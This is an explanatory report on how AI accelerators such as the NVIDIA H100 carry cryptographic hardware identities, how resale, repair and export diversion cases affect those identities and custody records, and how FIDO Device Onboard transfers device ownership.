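# Transferring and Reissuing Hardware Identities When Devices Are Resold or Repaired

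## What a hardware identity is and what resale and repair do to it

A hardware identity lets a device prove over a network which individual unit it is. At the factory, the maker puts a secret key into the device and issues a certificate that links this key to the maker and the unit. Laptops, servers and network switches have had these identities for years, mostly so an owner can tell a genuine machine from an impostor before it joins a network.

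AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, also have hardware identities. They are expensive enough that owners repair and resell them, and export rules restrict where sellers may send the most capable ones. Some are diverted anyway, which means that someone moves a controlled product to a user or country that its export authorisation does not allow. It is difficult to let an accelerator's identity survive resale and repair without making a diverted chip's history look legitimate. The custody record, the sequence of entries showing who held a device, when, and what they did to it, must also have no gaps.

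### Keys, certificates and attestation

Public-key cryptography uses two numbers generated together: a private key, which the holder keeps secret, and a public key, which the holder shares freely. The holder can sign any message with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one. To test whether a device holds a particular private key, a checker sends the device a fresh random number to sign. Replaying an earlier signature fails because it was made for a different number.

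Serial numbers can't be tested this way. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, says in its guide *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) that many devices store their identifier as a plain number in flash memory. A user or an attacker can change that number or copy it into another device.

With only a key, a checker can confirm that the same key answered twice, but not who made the device. That requires a certificate, which is a document containing the public key and some facts about the unit, signed by a certificate authority the checker already trusts. Authorities also certify one another, so certificates form a chain up to a root certificate, which its authority signs itself. The checker must have a true copy of the root beforehand. An authority can revoke a certificate it has issued, for instance after a key leaks.

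The NVIDIA H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres, makes a good worked example. NVIDIA publishes little about its internals, so Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed them from driver code, patents, a conference talk and their own experiments. During manufacture NVIDIA burns an identity key into fuses on the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. The part of a chip that holds this key, and on which its other security checks depend, is the root of trust. The patents and the talk disagree about which on-chip processor signs reports, though the checker sees the same procedure either way:

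1. When the GPU starts, code that nobody can rewrite loads the first firmware, authenticates it and measures a set of security fuses. From these measurements the chip derives a second key pair for signing reports, and it certifies the new public key with its identity key.
2. The checker collects five certificates. Two come from the GPU itself (one for the report-signing key, one for the device identity). The other three, for the provisioning authority, the model and the root, come from the driver on the host computer.
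3. Since a tampered driver could supply a false root, the checker throws that certificate away and substitutes its own copy. It then verifies the signatures up the chain and queries NVIDIA's online service to see whether any certificate has lost its validity.
4. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 records, each holding a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of some component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
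5. The checker compares these fingerprints with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.

In attestation, a device sends a remote checker a signed statement that proves its identity and reports its state. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the verifier, which appraises this statement, from the relying party, which acts on the result. For example, a cloud customer deciding whether to send confidential data to a rented GPU is a relying party.

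NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the result, which include certificate status, driver and firmware versions, hardware model, a unique identifier and whether debugging is on. No field records an owner, a buyer or a location. A smuggled H100 in good order should therefore pass just as a lawfully sold one does, unless NVIDIA has revoked its certificate. The list also includes a warning for certificates revoked with the reason "hold", which under the usual certificate rules is a suspension that the issuer can lift. A hold might suit a stolen unit that is later recovered, but someone has to report the theft first.

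### The maker's identity and the owner's credentials

Owners often want their own credentials on a device. IEEE's device identity standard, *802.1AR*, therefore distinguishes the initial device identifier (IDevID), which the maker installs and protects from modification, from local device identifiers (LDevIDs), which a network administrator may add later. The Trusted Computing Group compares the IDevID to a product's serial number plate and the LDevID to a company's asset tag.

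An IDevID records what the maker knew at production time, so it cannot include a network name or address from the place where the device ends up, as Pfaff notes in *Secure Device Identity Profile*. An LDevID can include these details. An IDevID also cannot name later owners, because the maker fixed its contents at the factory. Current ownership has to go into an LDevID or a record outside the device, and somebody must update it when the device changes hands.

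An IDevID should stay with the device through every sale. An LDevID should be removed when the owner who issued it sells the device, and a seller who forgets may hand the buyer a machine that the seller's network still admits. IEEE requires a binding that makes it infeasible to transfer an LDevID to a device with a different IDevID without the private key behind the binding. If a technician replaces the part that holds the IDevID during a repair, the machine also loses the owner's credentials, and the owner has to issue new ones or register the machine again.

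Whether an owner can add credentials depends on the component. On the ConnectX-9, a network card, the factory certificate chain occupies one numbered slot and customers can load their own chains into other slots, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. The separate root-of-trust chips in the company's networking systems support only NVIDIA's own certificates (NVIDIA, 2026).

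### Identity, control, ownership and possession

People speak of selling "the machine" as if everything about it changed hands together. With a device like the H100, a sale or repair can move four things separately:

- Identity is the key and its certificate. It stays with the silicon, whoever has paid for it.
- Control is the technical power to configure the device.
- Legal ownership depends on contracts and courts, and need leave no trace on the chip.
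- Physical possession belongs to whoever has the device in their building.

A leasing company can own a server that sits in someone else's data centre while a third firm's engineers configure it. A thief takes possession of a device but doesn't become its owner. A warranty repair can leave a device with a workshop for a month, and if the workshop sends back a different GPU, the customer has the same product under the same purchase but with a new hardware identity.

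Control of an H100 is split between whoever runs the host, who chooses the settings, and NVIDIA, which decides which firmware can run. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the attacker may be a cloud administrator with physical or remote access, able to change the GPU's settings, try to load altered firmware, or move the GPU from one customer's virtual machine to another's. Secure boot blocks firmware that lacks a trusted signature. The design protects the customer's data from the operator, but preventing the operator from taking the server away is outside its scope. Other systems let a seller sign over control of a device, as FIDO Device Onboard does with its ownership vouchers.

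NVIDIA ties support entitlements to a company, bars their transfer, and may end them when the product goes to another party. A second-hand buyer could therefore own and possess a GPU, have full use of its settings and see it pass attestation, but still have no right to NVIDIA's support. Such rules plausibly give buyer and seller a reason not to disclose the sale, which would make any custody record that relies on their reports less complete.

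### The layers of an accelerator

"An H100" can mean any of several nested objects. The die shares a sealed package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The package sits on a board, which is either a card that plugs into a slot or a module that bolts onto a server baseboard alongside other modules. Identifying numbers and keys attach to different levels of this hardware.

| Layer | What it carries | Effect of replacing it |
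|---|---|---|
| Die | Fused identity key | The old identity leaves; the new die brings its own |
| Memory stacks | Storage beside the die; the identity key is not here | Changes to memory can alter what attestation measures while the key stays |
| Card or module | Printed serial number, stored configuration and usage data | Swapping the whole unit takes the die's key with it; moving a die to another board parts the key from the printed number |
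| Baseboard and server | Chassis serial number, keys in the server's own security chip | GPU keys stay intact; the server's key may change |

Ordinary repairs affect most of these layers. Dell has instructions for replacing a single failed H100 inside a server, which removes one GPU identity from the server but leaves the chassis number unchanged. In Lenovo's *Remove the H100 GPU baseboard*, the technician first removes all the GPU modules. If the same modules go onto the new baseboard, every GPU keeps its key. The server's trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that stores keys and attests to the computer's state, can also be replaced. NVIDIA's *Trusted Platform Module Replacement* covers this procedure for its H100 and H200 servers. Replacing the TPM changes the server's key but not the GPUs' keys.

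A server has no single identity to preserve. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a complex product may contain many roots of trust from different suppliers, and Birkholz and colleagues define a composite device as one whose trustworthiness must be judged by appraising all its parts. A custody record that tracks only the chassis number will not show that someone has removed a GPU and sold it.

The serial number on an invoice is normally the one on the label, and NVIDIA (2023) explains how to read it from the card, in software or through the server's management controller. NVIDIA warns in the documentation for its command-line tool, nvidia-smi, that several GPUs on one board may share a board serial number. Each GPU also has its own unique identifier, but it isn't printed on any label. No field in the attestation result is labelled as the printed serial number, so matching an invoice to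 an attested chip requires a table linking the two, which the maker is the obvious party to keep.

If a workshop desolders a GPU package and mounts it on another board, the fused key is then paired with a different printed number. The usage history probably changes too, since NVIDIA describes a small persistent store on the board that holds error records and "black box" data, including cumulative running time. A heavily used die on a lightly used board would then appear to have run for less time than it has.

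After a memory repair, a GPU can fail attestation even though its identity survives. On certain GPUs of the H100's generation, NVIDIA can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by programming fuses during diagnostics, so the customer doesn't have to return the GPU. The repair changes the hardware measurements, and drivers older than version r550.127.05 reject the new measurements. The resulting errors are measurement mismatches, not certificate chain failures, so the GPU appears to keep its identity. Until the owner upgrades the driver, a remote checker cannot easily distinguish this genuine GPU from a tampered one.

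### Six events and two ways to fail

Six events in a device's life put its identity or its custody record at risk:

- At first sale the record opens. The first buyer may be a server maker or distributor, so the maker's own sales file need not show the final user.
- Resale moves ownership and possession and leaves the maker's key alone. Local credentials need removing, and somebody has to report the new holder.
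- A warranty return adds holders. Under NVIDIA's *GPU Expert Support*, customers must send faulty GPUs back through the server maker, and the unit that returns may be a different one.
- Component replacement changes one member of the set of identities in a server, often without touching the chassis number.
- Refurbishment can combine parts from several machines, each with its own past, into one product.
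- Scrapping should close the record. If the die still works and its certificate is still valid, the identity remains usable.

Resale and repair can cause two opposite problems. The first is that a legitimate device can lose its identity. For example, a remote checker may reject a properly repaired server, perhaps because nobody has registered the key in a new part. The second is identity laundering, in which a diverted, stolen or scrapped device gains a record that makes it look lawful. A simple method is to put a scrapped card's label on a diverted card, which attestation defeats only if the buyer checks the key as well as the label. A more ambitious fraudster presents the diverted device as a repaired one and asks for new credentials. Cryptography does little to prevent this, because the new certificate would be genuine.

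Tightening the rules against one failure tends to worsen the other. If only the maker can certify replacements, laundering is harder, but independent repairers depend on the maker. The TPM keys in NVIDIA's switch trays work roughly this way: NVIDIA has an authority at the provisioning facility certify them, so an outside workshop can fit a part but cannot certify it within NVIDIA's chain. If any workshop can re-enroll a machine, honest owners get back online quickly, but so do dishonest ones. The memory-channel problem was easy to solve because the key survived and newer drivers accept the altered measurements. A replacement die, however, has no cryptographic link to the die it replaces, so someone has to state that the replacement took place, and a checker has to decide whether to believe them.

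## Used, repaired and diverted AI accelerators

Accelerators break down often enough for that decision to come up regularly. Industry sources told Reuters in July 2025 that an NVIDIA GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on how heavily it is used and how often it is maintained (BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, 2025). At that rate, an operator with 1,000 ageing GPUs would send 200 to 500 for repair each year. This is only a trade estimate from anonymous sources who gave no sample or method, and who worked in a market where some GPUs had run around the clock for years without the maker's support.

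Outside China, the same sources said, NVIDIA's warranty normally runs for three years, and the company usually replaces a defective GPU during that time. The custody record then needs one entry to close the old key and another to open the new one. After the warranty expires, an owner has more reason to pay for a repair, which usually preserves the die and its key. Three years falls inside the two-to-five-year range, so a record system would have to handle both replacements and repairs routinely. Second-hand owners may turn to independent workshops sooner, because NVIDIA bars the transfer of support entitlements.

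Resales are harder to count than repairs, because any count depends on buyers and sellers reporting private sales.

### The repair market in China

NVIDIA cannot legally supply repairs or replacements for restricted products in China, so independent workshops repair them. About a dozen small companies offered this service by mid-2025, according to two of them in Shenzhen that mostly repair H100s. The United States banned sales of the H100 to China in September 2022, before the chip's launch, so an H100 being repaired in Shenzhen was almost certainly diverted. An A100, the previous model, might not have been, since it had been on the market for more than two years when the same ban took effect. Chinese law doesn't forbid buying, selling or repairing either chip.

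One of the two firms had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it began repairing AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 a month and tests them in a room that imitates a customer's data centre and has space for 256 servers. The other firm moved from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025 and can repair up to 200 a month.

At full capacity the two firms would repair 8,400 chips a year. If each chip needs a repair every two to five years, that implies roughly 17,000 to 42,000 chips in use. This estimate is rough. The firms supplied their own capacity figures and may not run at capacity, and some of the chips they fix may have entered China lawfully, but the estimate leaves out the other ten or so workshops.

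An NVIDIA spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support is a "nonstarter", technically and economically. The workshops' prices suggest that it can be economical. The first firm charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, and the second charges about 10 per cent of the GPU's original price. A server with eight H20s, the weaker model that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US rules, probably costs more than 1 million yuan, or 125,000 yuan per GPU. Fixing an H100 therefore costs less than a sixth as much as buying an H20, and companies that train large language models would probably prefer the H100. The prices don't show how well or how long the repaired GPUs run.

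The workshops test software, repair fans, find and fix faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replace broken parts. Most of this work should not change a GPU's identity, but memory repairs might, because a workshop that replaces the whole sealed package also replaces the key. BNN Bloomberg's published list of services does not include moving a die onto a donor board. A shop that repairs circuit boards presumably has some of the skills needed, but that is weak evidence that anyone is doing this with data-centre GPUs.

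A diverted H100 can stay in service for years and change hands several times without returning to NVIDIA, and no official record would show any repairs.

### Dummy servers in a rented warehouse

US court cases show how accelerators get to China. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro): Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and broker. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns its people, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

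Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as though for its own use. The manufacturer shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The department gives a figure for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers went to China, though news reports often describe the entire $2.5 billion as diverted.

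As Company-1's orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance staff put holds on shipments and started audits. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for all its purchases.

The defendants allegedly supplied thousands of dummies, which were non-working physical replicas of the real servers. They staged some for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025 and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly removed labels and serial-number stickers and put them on the dummies and their boxes, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. Sun then made false statements to a Commerce officer about the missing servers, according to the indictment as reported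 in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to the three conspiracies charged in March (to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States) and to a fourth count, conspiracy to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so the claims about them remain allegations. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

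An inspector who asked each server for an attestation would have exposed the dummies, because a replica without a working GPU has no key to sign with. She would also have needed a table linking serial numbers to keys and a way to confirm that each answer came from the machine in front of her. A genuine GPU in another country could sign the same challenge if someone relayed it.

### False labels on real GPUs

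Operation Gatekeeper, a separate US investigation, involved real GPUs with false labels. In *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn account, Commerce Department agent Fox (2025) reports that on 12 May 2025 an undercover agent in a New Jersey warehouse watched two men cover the NVIDIA labels on GPU baseboards with preprinted labels for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. One of the men told the agent that the change was for export purposes. By the next day, the boxes had new serial numbers and were marked as containing an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan. Since March, a New York shipping company had been filing export declarations for "adapters", which it marked as needing no licence.

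The Commerce Department detained about $30.3 million worth of equipment, including 91 baseboards that each hold eight H200s. It also detained 23 NVIDIA baseboards whose model the agents could not identify because the labels had been altered. Those boards probably still held working keys. If the agents had installed them in a compatible server and requested their certificates, they would presumably have learned the model and identity of each GPU.

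The smugglers believed that the undercover agent had stolen the goods, and they offered him $1 million to return them but insisted on an inspection before paying. Six inspectors opened every box and checked the contents against an inventory, with photographs of the NVIDIA labels and of baseboards with the substitute labels. The smugglers could therefore still identify stock that a customs officer would have been unable to identify from the labels alone.

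A cooperating witness told agents that Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia IT company that employed at least four of the inspectors, rejected fake labels for another shipment because they might look suspicious. The witness removed the NVIDIA labels without replacing them, and the GPUs later left the country. Prosecutors charged Yuan with conspiring to violate export controls. They charged Fanyue "Tom" Gong, whose workers allegedly did some of the relabelling, with conspiring to smuggle goods. The allegations in both cases were unproven when the department announced the charges in December 2025.

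The case against Alan Hao Hsu is better established, because he and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the purchases.

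According to The Wire China, Hsu's plea agreement identifies Lenovo as the seller. Hsu initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 GPUs from Lenovo for around $160 million, or about $23,000 each. Lenovo described the deal as a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified its identity and paperwork, and the court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. The seller's records therefore contained a false customer from the first sale, and a system that accurately transferred the GPUs' identities through every later resale and repair would have preserved that false entry.

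### Resale through other countries

Intermediaries can divert a server without altering any part of it. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Prosecutors say he told chip manufacturers that the users were in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where this hardware did not need an export licence, and then had freight forwarders ship it onward.

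One purchase order in the indictment covers 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each. A packing list shows them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). If the allegation is right, the packing list correctly recorded the first leg of the journey but not where the servers ended up. The charges against Lui are unproven.

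No charges have been announced in the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys NVIDIA GPUs and rents out computing time on them. Megaspeed emerged in 2023 when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm, set up an offshore unit in Singapore, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The article summarises an October 2025 *New York Times* investigation, which alleged that Megaspeed spent about $2 billion on NVIDIA processors and either made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China.

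These two allegations would leave different evidence. Megaspeed manages data-centre access for Chinese firms, including Alibaba. A GPU that a Chinese customer uses remotely stays in its declared location with its declared owner, so even a perfect custody record would look normal. If the GPU were re-exported, a record that still showed it in that location would be false.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with export controls. NVIDIA said in December 2025 that an internal review had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, as reported in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Singapore's police are conducting their own investigation.

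Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* sets out a timeline of the investigation that the US Justice and Commerce Departments published in November 2026. Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The investigation is now criminal, and the Justice Department has taken the lead. The departments' statement did not announce charges against Megaspeed or Huang.

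A *New York Times* report claims that large shipments of NVIDIA chips continued to reach Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, for eight months after the listing, either directly from NVIDIA or through third parties. NVIDIA responded that the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Either way, a seller that screens buyers by name also needs to know which companies own which. A custody record needs to show this too, because a transfer from a parent company to its subsidiary can look like a sale between unrelated companies.

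### How much hardware is diverted

NVIDIA considers the problem small. In early October 2026, according to a Spanish-language report by the news site Infobae, the company sent *MIT Technology Review* a statement that authorities and the media had found only insignificant diversion of controlled US products, a tiny amount compared with the computing capacity China already has. The statement covers only diversion that has been found, and comparing it with China's total capacity could make even substantial diversion look small.

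The US government's figures point to a much larger problem in absolute terms. The total is about $970 million across the $510 million that prosecutors tie to a few weeks of Company-1's shipments, the $300 million in the Lui case and the $160 million in Hsu's plea. That total includes some shipments that Hsu only attempted, and the Lui figure is an allegation. The Justice and Commerce Departments say they have charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors.

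None of these figures estimates the total flow of smuggled chips. Prosecutors count only what they have caught, and they have an interest in showing that enforcement works, while NVIDIA has an interest in a low number. The Shenzhen workshops provide a partial check independent of both. Two small firms would be unlikely to have enough work for thousands of repairs a year if only a few chips were being smuggled, though smuggled chips could still make up a modest share of China's computing capacity. In late 2026, according to the journalist Eastland, NVIDIA announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. The announcement came before any vote on the final defence bill containing the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking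 of exported chips.

### Five laundering routes

The cases document two ways of laundering an accelerator's identity, and the way accelerators carry their identities suggests three more.

| Route | Effect on the record | Evidence for AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | The printed numbers no longer match the hardware; the key is unchanged | Documented: agents watched people relabel GPUs in New Jersey |
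| Resale through intermediaries | The named buyer is not the real user; key and label are both genuine | Documented: Hsu pleaded guilty; other cases are allegations |
| Transplanted components | A die's key ends up behind another board's serial number and usage history | Conceivable: Chinese workshops repair boards and memory |
| False scrapping | The record closes although the die still works | Conceivable |
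| Substitution during a warranty return | A diverted unit takes a lawful unit's place, or the reverse | Conceivable |

The SANDKYAN labels disguised a controlled GPU as an uncontrolled part so that it could leave the country. In the Supermicro case, serial numbers were allegedly put on replicas so that servers already in China would appear never to have left the warehouse. Checking each device's keys as well as its labels would defeat both schemes.

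Key checks are much less effective against intermediaries, because the device matches its certificate and the false information is about who holds it. Investigators found these schemes through bank transfers, shipping records, emails and warehouse visits. A custody record could help them by requiring each holder to sign for the device, which would make a named person responsible for any false entry. However, a shell company could also sign unless somebody checked who owned it.

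A criminal would transplant a GPU onto a donor board to get that board's clean serial number. A buyer who looked up the number would find a lawful sale, and the GPU would still pass attestation. A table linking serial numbers to keys would expose the mismatch, but honest repairs can produce the same mismatch. The table would therefore need to record repairs, and a fraudster could try to report a transplant as a repair.

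An owner could end a GPU's record by falsely reporting it as destroyed and then sell it, much as scrapped aircraft parts have returned to use. The maker could respond by revoking the certificate of every unit reported as scrapped, so the GPU would fail attestation wherever someone checked it. Revocation would not affect a buyer who never intends to use attestation.

Warranty substitution would be the most valuable of the five to a launderer. Someone who sent in a diverted, broken GPU under a lawful unit's paperwork would get back a working replacement with a new key and a genuine certificate. A dishonest repair handler could also keep a customer's repairable GPU and record it as beyond repair. The maker is well placed to stop the false warranty claim, since it receives the hardware and can compare the key with its sales file before it ships a replacement. But a GPU that has failed badly enough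 may be unable to sign anything, leaving the maker to rely on the serial number on the label.

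## FIDO Device Onboard: passing on a device with a signed ownership voucher

FIDO Device Onboard (FDO) is an existing system from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group better known for standards that replace passwords. Each holder signs a device's ownership voucher when passing the device on. The voucher is a chain of signed public keys that transfers the right to take control of the device, which can stay switched off in its box. *FIDO Device Onboard* (2026) specifies the current version, 2.0, and became a Proposed Standard in April 2026.

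The FIDO Alliance wrote FDO for connected devices that companies install in large numbers, such as sensors and gateways, though it now recommends the standard for other equipment too. Before such a device can work, it needs the secrets and settings that connect it to its owner's management system. Supplying them is called onboarding. Technicians mostly do this by hand, which is slow and costly and requires the owner to trust the technician, as Bussa, Sisto and Valenza (2023) point out in *Formal Verification of the FDO Protocol*. FDO automates onboarding, and the maker doesn't need to know in advance who the customer will be.

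### The factory step

Before FDO begins, the device already has an attestation key pair and the maker has a certificate chain for it. Together these are its device identity. The factory then adds a second set of credentials whose only purpose is to transfer control. In the example procedure that the FIDO Alliance provides, called Device Initialize, this takes four steps:

1. The device sends the factory's computer an identifying mark, such as a serial number, if it has one.
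2. The computer replies with the voucher's header. This contains a random 128-bit identifier (the GUID), instructions for finding the future owner, a description of the device type, a public key belonging to the maker, and a hash of the device's certificate chain.
3. The device generates a secret and uses it to compute a keyed hash (HMAC) of the header. Unlike an ordinary hash, nobody can compute or check an HMAC without the secret. The device stores the secret, the GUID, the instructions and a hash of the maker's public key, and it returns the HMAC.
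4. The computer combines the header, the HMAC and the certificate chain into a voucher. Nobody has sold the device yet, so the voucher's list of entries is empty.

The voucher stays off the device. The maker can send it along the supply chain by any means, or keep it on a server and let buyers log in to download it. The HMAC protects against tampering in transit. If someone reprograms the device with new FDO credentials after the maker issues the voucher, the secret changes and the HMAC no longer matches.

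This procedure assumes a secure factory. The open-source project fdo-rs warns in *Device Initialize Protocol over Untrusted Networks* that Device Initialize has no protection of its own beyond possible encryption of the connection, so an attacker on the local network could interfere with it. Makers may use a different method if it leaves the same credentials on the device. They may also carry out the step later and outside the original factory, provided the site is physically secure, so a refurbisher could do it.

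### How each holder signs for the next

When maker A sells the device to distributor B, A adds an entry to the voucher. The entry contains a hash of whatever came before it, a hash of the GUID and device type, and B's public key. A signs all of this with the private key that matches the public key in the header. When B sells to C, B signs a new entry containing C's public key. In general:

entry *n* = holder *n* − 1's signature on (hash of entry *n* − 1, hash of GUID and device type, holder *n*'s public key)

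For the first entry, the hash covers the header and its HMAC. A seller needs only its own private key and the buyer's public key, and the device is not involved in the transfer.

Anyone with a copy of the voucher can check every signature and hash in turn. If someone alters an entry or removes one from the middle, the next entry's hash no longer matches. But a voucher with entries cut off the end still passes, because the shorter version was valid before the later sales.

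A voucher can have up to 255 entries, but the practical limit may be much lower. The FIDO Alliance recommends that the servers that help devices find their owners accept no more than ten entries per voucher, to prevent attackers from overloading the servers.

### How the device and its owner find and check each other

The device has no record of who bought it, so before switching it on, C registers with a rendezvous server whose address is in the voucher header's instructions. C sends the server the voucher and a network address, signing both with the private key that matches the public key in the voucher's last entry. The server stores the address with the device's GUID for a limited time, which the FIDO Alliance envisions as anything from a day to a couple of weeks. When C switches the device on, it contacts the server, proves its identity and receives C's address. The server is not told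 directly whether onboarding succeeded.

Every version 2.0 device must also look for a rendezvous server on its local network. A company can therefore onboard hardware at a site without internet access, and without the manufacturer knowing.

C takes control of the device in the final stage, Transfer Ownership Protocol 2 (TO2), which runs directly between the device and C's server. Each side signs a fresh random number from the other. Version 2.0 lists the device's proof first, but the owner's proof came first in the earlier versions that Bussa and colleagues studied.

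1. The device signs with its attestation key. C's server checks the signature against the certificate chain in the voucher, and should also check that nobody has revoked the certificates.
2. C's server sends the voucher and signs with C's private key. The device checks that the maker's key matches its stored hash, recomputes the HMAC with its secret, and follows the signatures from entry to entry until it reaches C's public key. It then uses that key to check C's signature.
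3. Over an encrypted connection, C's server replaces the device's GUID, its rendezvous instructions and the stored hash of the maker's key.
4. C's server also installs the settings, software and credentials that the device needs for normal work. These can include a certificate from C's own authority, which would serve as an LDevID.
5. The device creates a new secret and gives C an HMAC for a new voucher.

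FDO then goes dormant, and C's ordinary management software takes over.

### Worked example: from A to D

Suppose that A makes a server, B distributes it, C is the first user and D later buys it second-hand.

| Event | Public key in the voucher's header | Holders in the entries | What the device stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finishes the server | A's | None | Hash of A's key, first GUID, first secret |
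| A sells to B | A's | B | No change |
| B sells to C | A's | B, C | No change |
| C onboards the server | C's (new voucher) | None | Hash of C's key, second GUID, second secret |
| C sells to D | C's | D | No change |
| D onboards the server | D's (new voucher) | None | Hash of D's key, third GUID, third secret |

Only the attestation key and its certificate stay the same from the first row to the last.

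To resell the server, C builds a voucher from the new header and HMAC, and signs D's public key as the first entry. This entry is required because rendezvous servers must reject vouchers with no entries. C also has to switch FDO back on, for example with a command on the server, and should remove its own data and credentials. D then registers with a rendezvous server and onboards the machine as C did.

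The voucher that D receives starts with C and does not list A or B as holders. D may still learn who made the server, because the certificate chain comes with the voucher, but D cannot tell from the voucher how many users came before C.

Removing the old entries has a security purpose. B can keep a copy of the voucher from when it ended with B's key, but that copy is useless once C has onboarded the server, because the server no longer stores the hash of A's key or the secret behind the old HMAC. Replacing these credentials stops earlier holders from using their vouchers, and it also discards the ownership history.

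Version 2.0 has three disposition codes for these credentials. Resale replaces them, as in the example. Credential reuse leaves them in place so that the old voucher keeps working, and disable turns FDO off. With credential reuse, C could add D to the original voucher, giving D a custody record that lists B, C and D in order. But B's old copy would also keep working, so B could try to claim D's server if it ever ran FDO again.

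Some devices don't support resale through FDO, and the FIDO Alliance's 2020 draft included a section on such devices. An owner can still sell one, but the buyer needs another way to take control, such as a reset followed by a new factory step.

### Returns and repairs

A return can also shorten a voucher's history. Suppose B sells an unopened server to a customer who sends it back for a refund. The customer signs the voucher back to B, and the FIDO Alliance explicitly allows B to delete every entry after the first one that contains B's key. If B does so, the next buyer's voucher will look as if B had never sold the server before. For an ordinary distributor this is just tidying up, but it would also hide a month that the server spent at an undeclared address.

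Repairs can break the link between a device and its voucher. If a workshop erases the storage that holds the FDO credentials, the voucher stops working, even if the attestation key survives. Someone then has to repeat the factory step and issue a new voucher. If the repair replaces the part that holds the attestation key, the certificate chain in the old voucher is also wrong, and the new part needs a certificate that buyers will accept. (On some computers, that part is a TPM, for which the FIDO Alliance (2023) has drafted guidance.)

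The new voucher does not refer to the old one. Whether an honest workshop restores a damaged server or a thief manages to reset a stolen one, the server would end up with a new voucher that lists no earlier holders. A buyer could still identify the stolen server by its attestation key if the key survived the reset and the buyer had a list of stolen devices to check it against.

Resetting a device to factory condition also invalidates any outstanding vouchers. In *FIDO Device Onboard: Privacy Considerations* (2022), the FIDO Alliance notes that devices don't have to support this kind of reset and that it may not be the best option for a sale between owners.

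### A dishonest distributor

Bussa and colleagues tested whether FDO's security depends on honest sellers. They modeled the protocol mathematically and checked it with ProVerif, a tool that searches for attacks by someone who can read, change and replay messages but cannot break the cryptography. They asked whether an attacker could learn the key that protects the connection between device and owner, or impersonate either of them.

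The protocol held up against an outsider and against an attacker who legitimately owned a different device from the same maker, but it failed against a dishonest intermediary. In the A-to-D example, B could sell the server to C but keep the shorter voucher that ends with B's key. The server has been off the whole time, so it has no record of the last sale and would accept either voucher.

Before C finished onboarding, B could use the shorter voucher to register its own address with the rendezvous server and prevent the device from ever finding C. This works even if C registers first, because a later registration overwrites an earlier one. B could also go on to complete TO2 and take full control of the device. Impersonating the device to C is much harder. Using ProVerif, the researchers found a way to do it only if C didn't know the maker's real public key, which they considered unrealistic.

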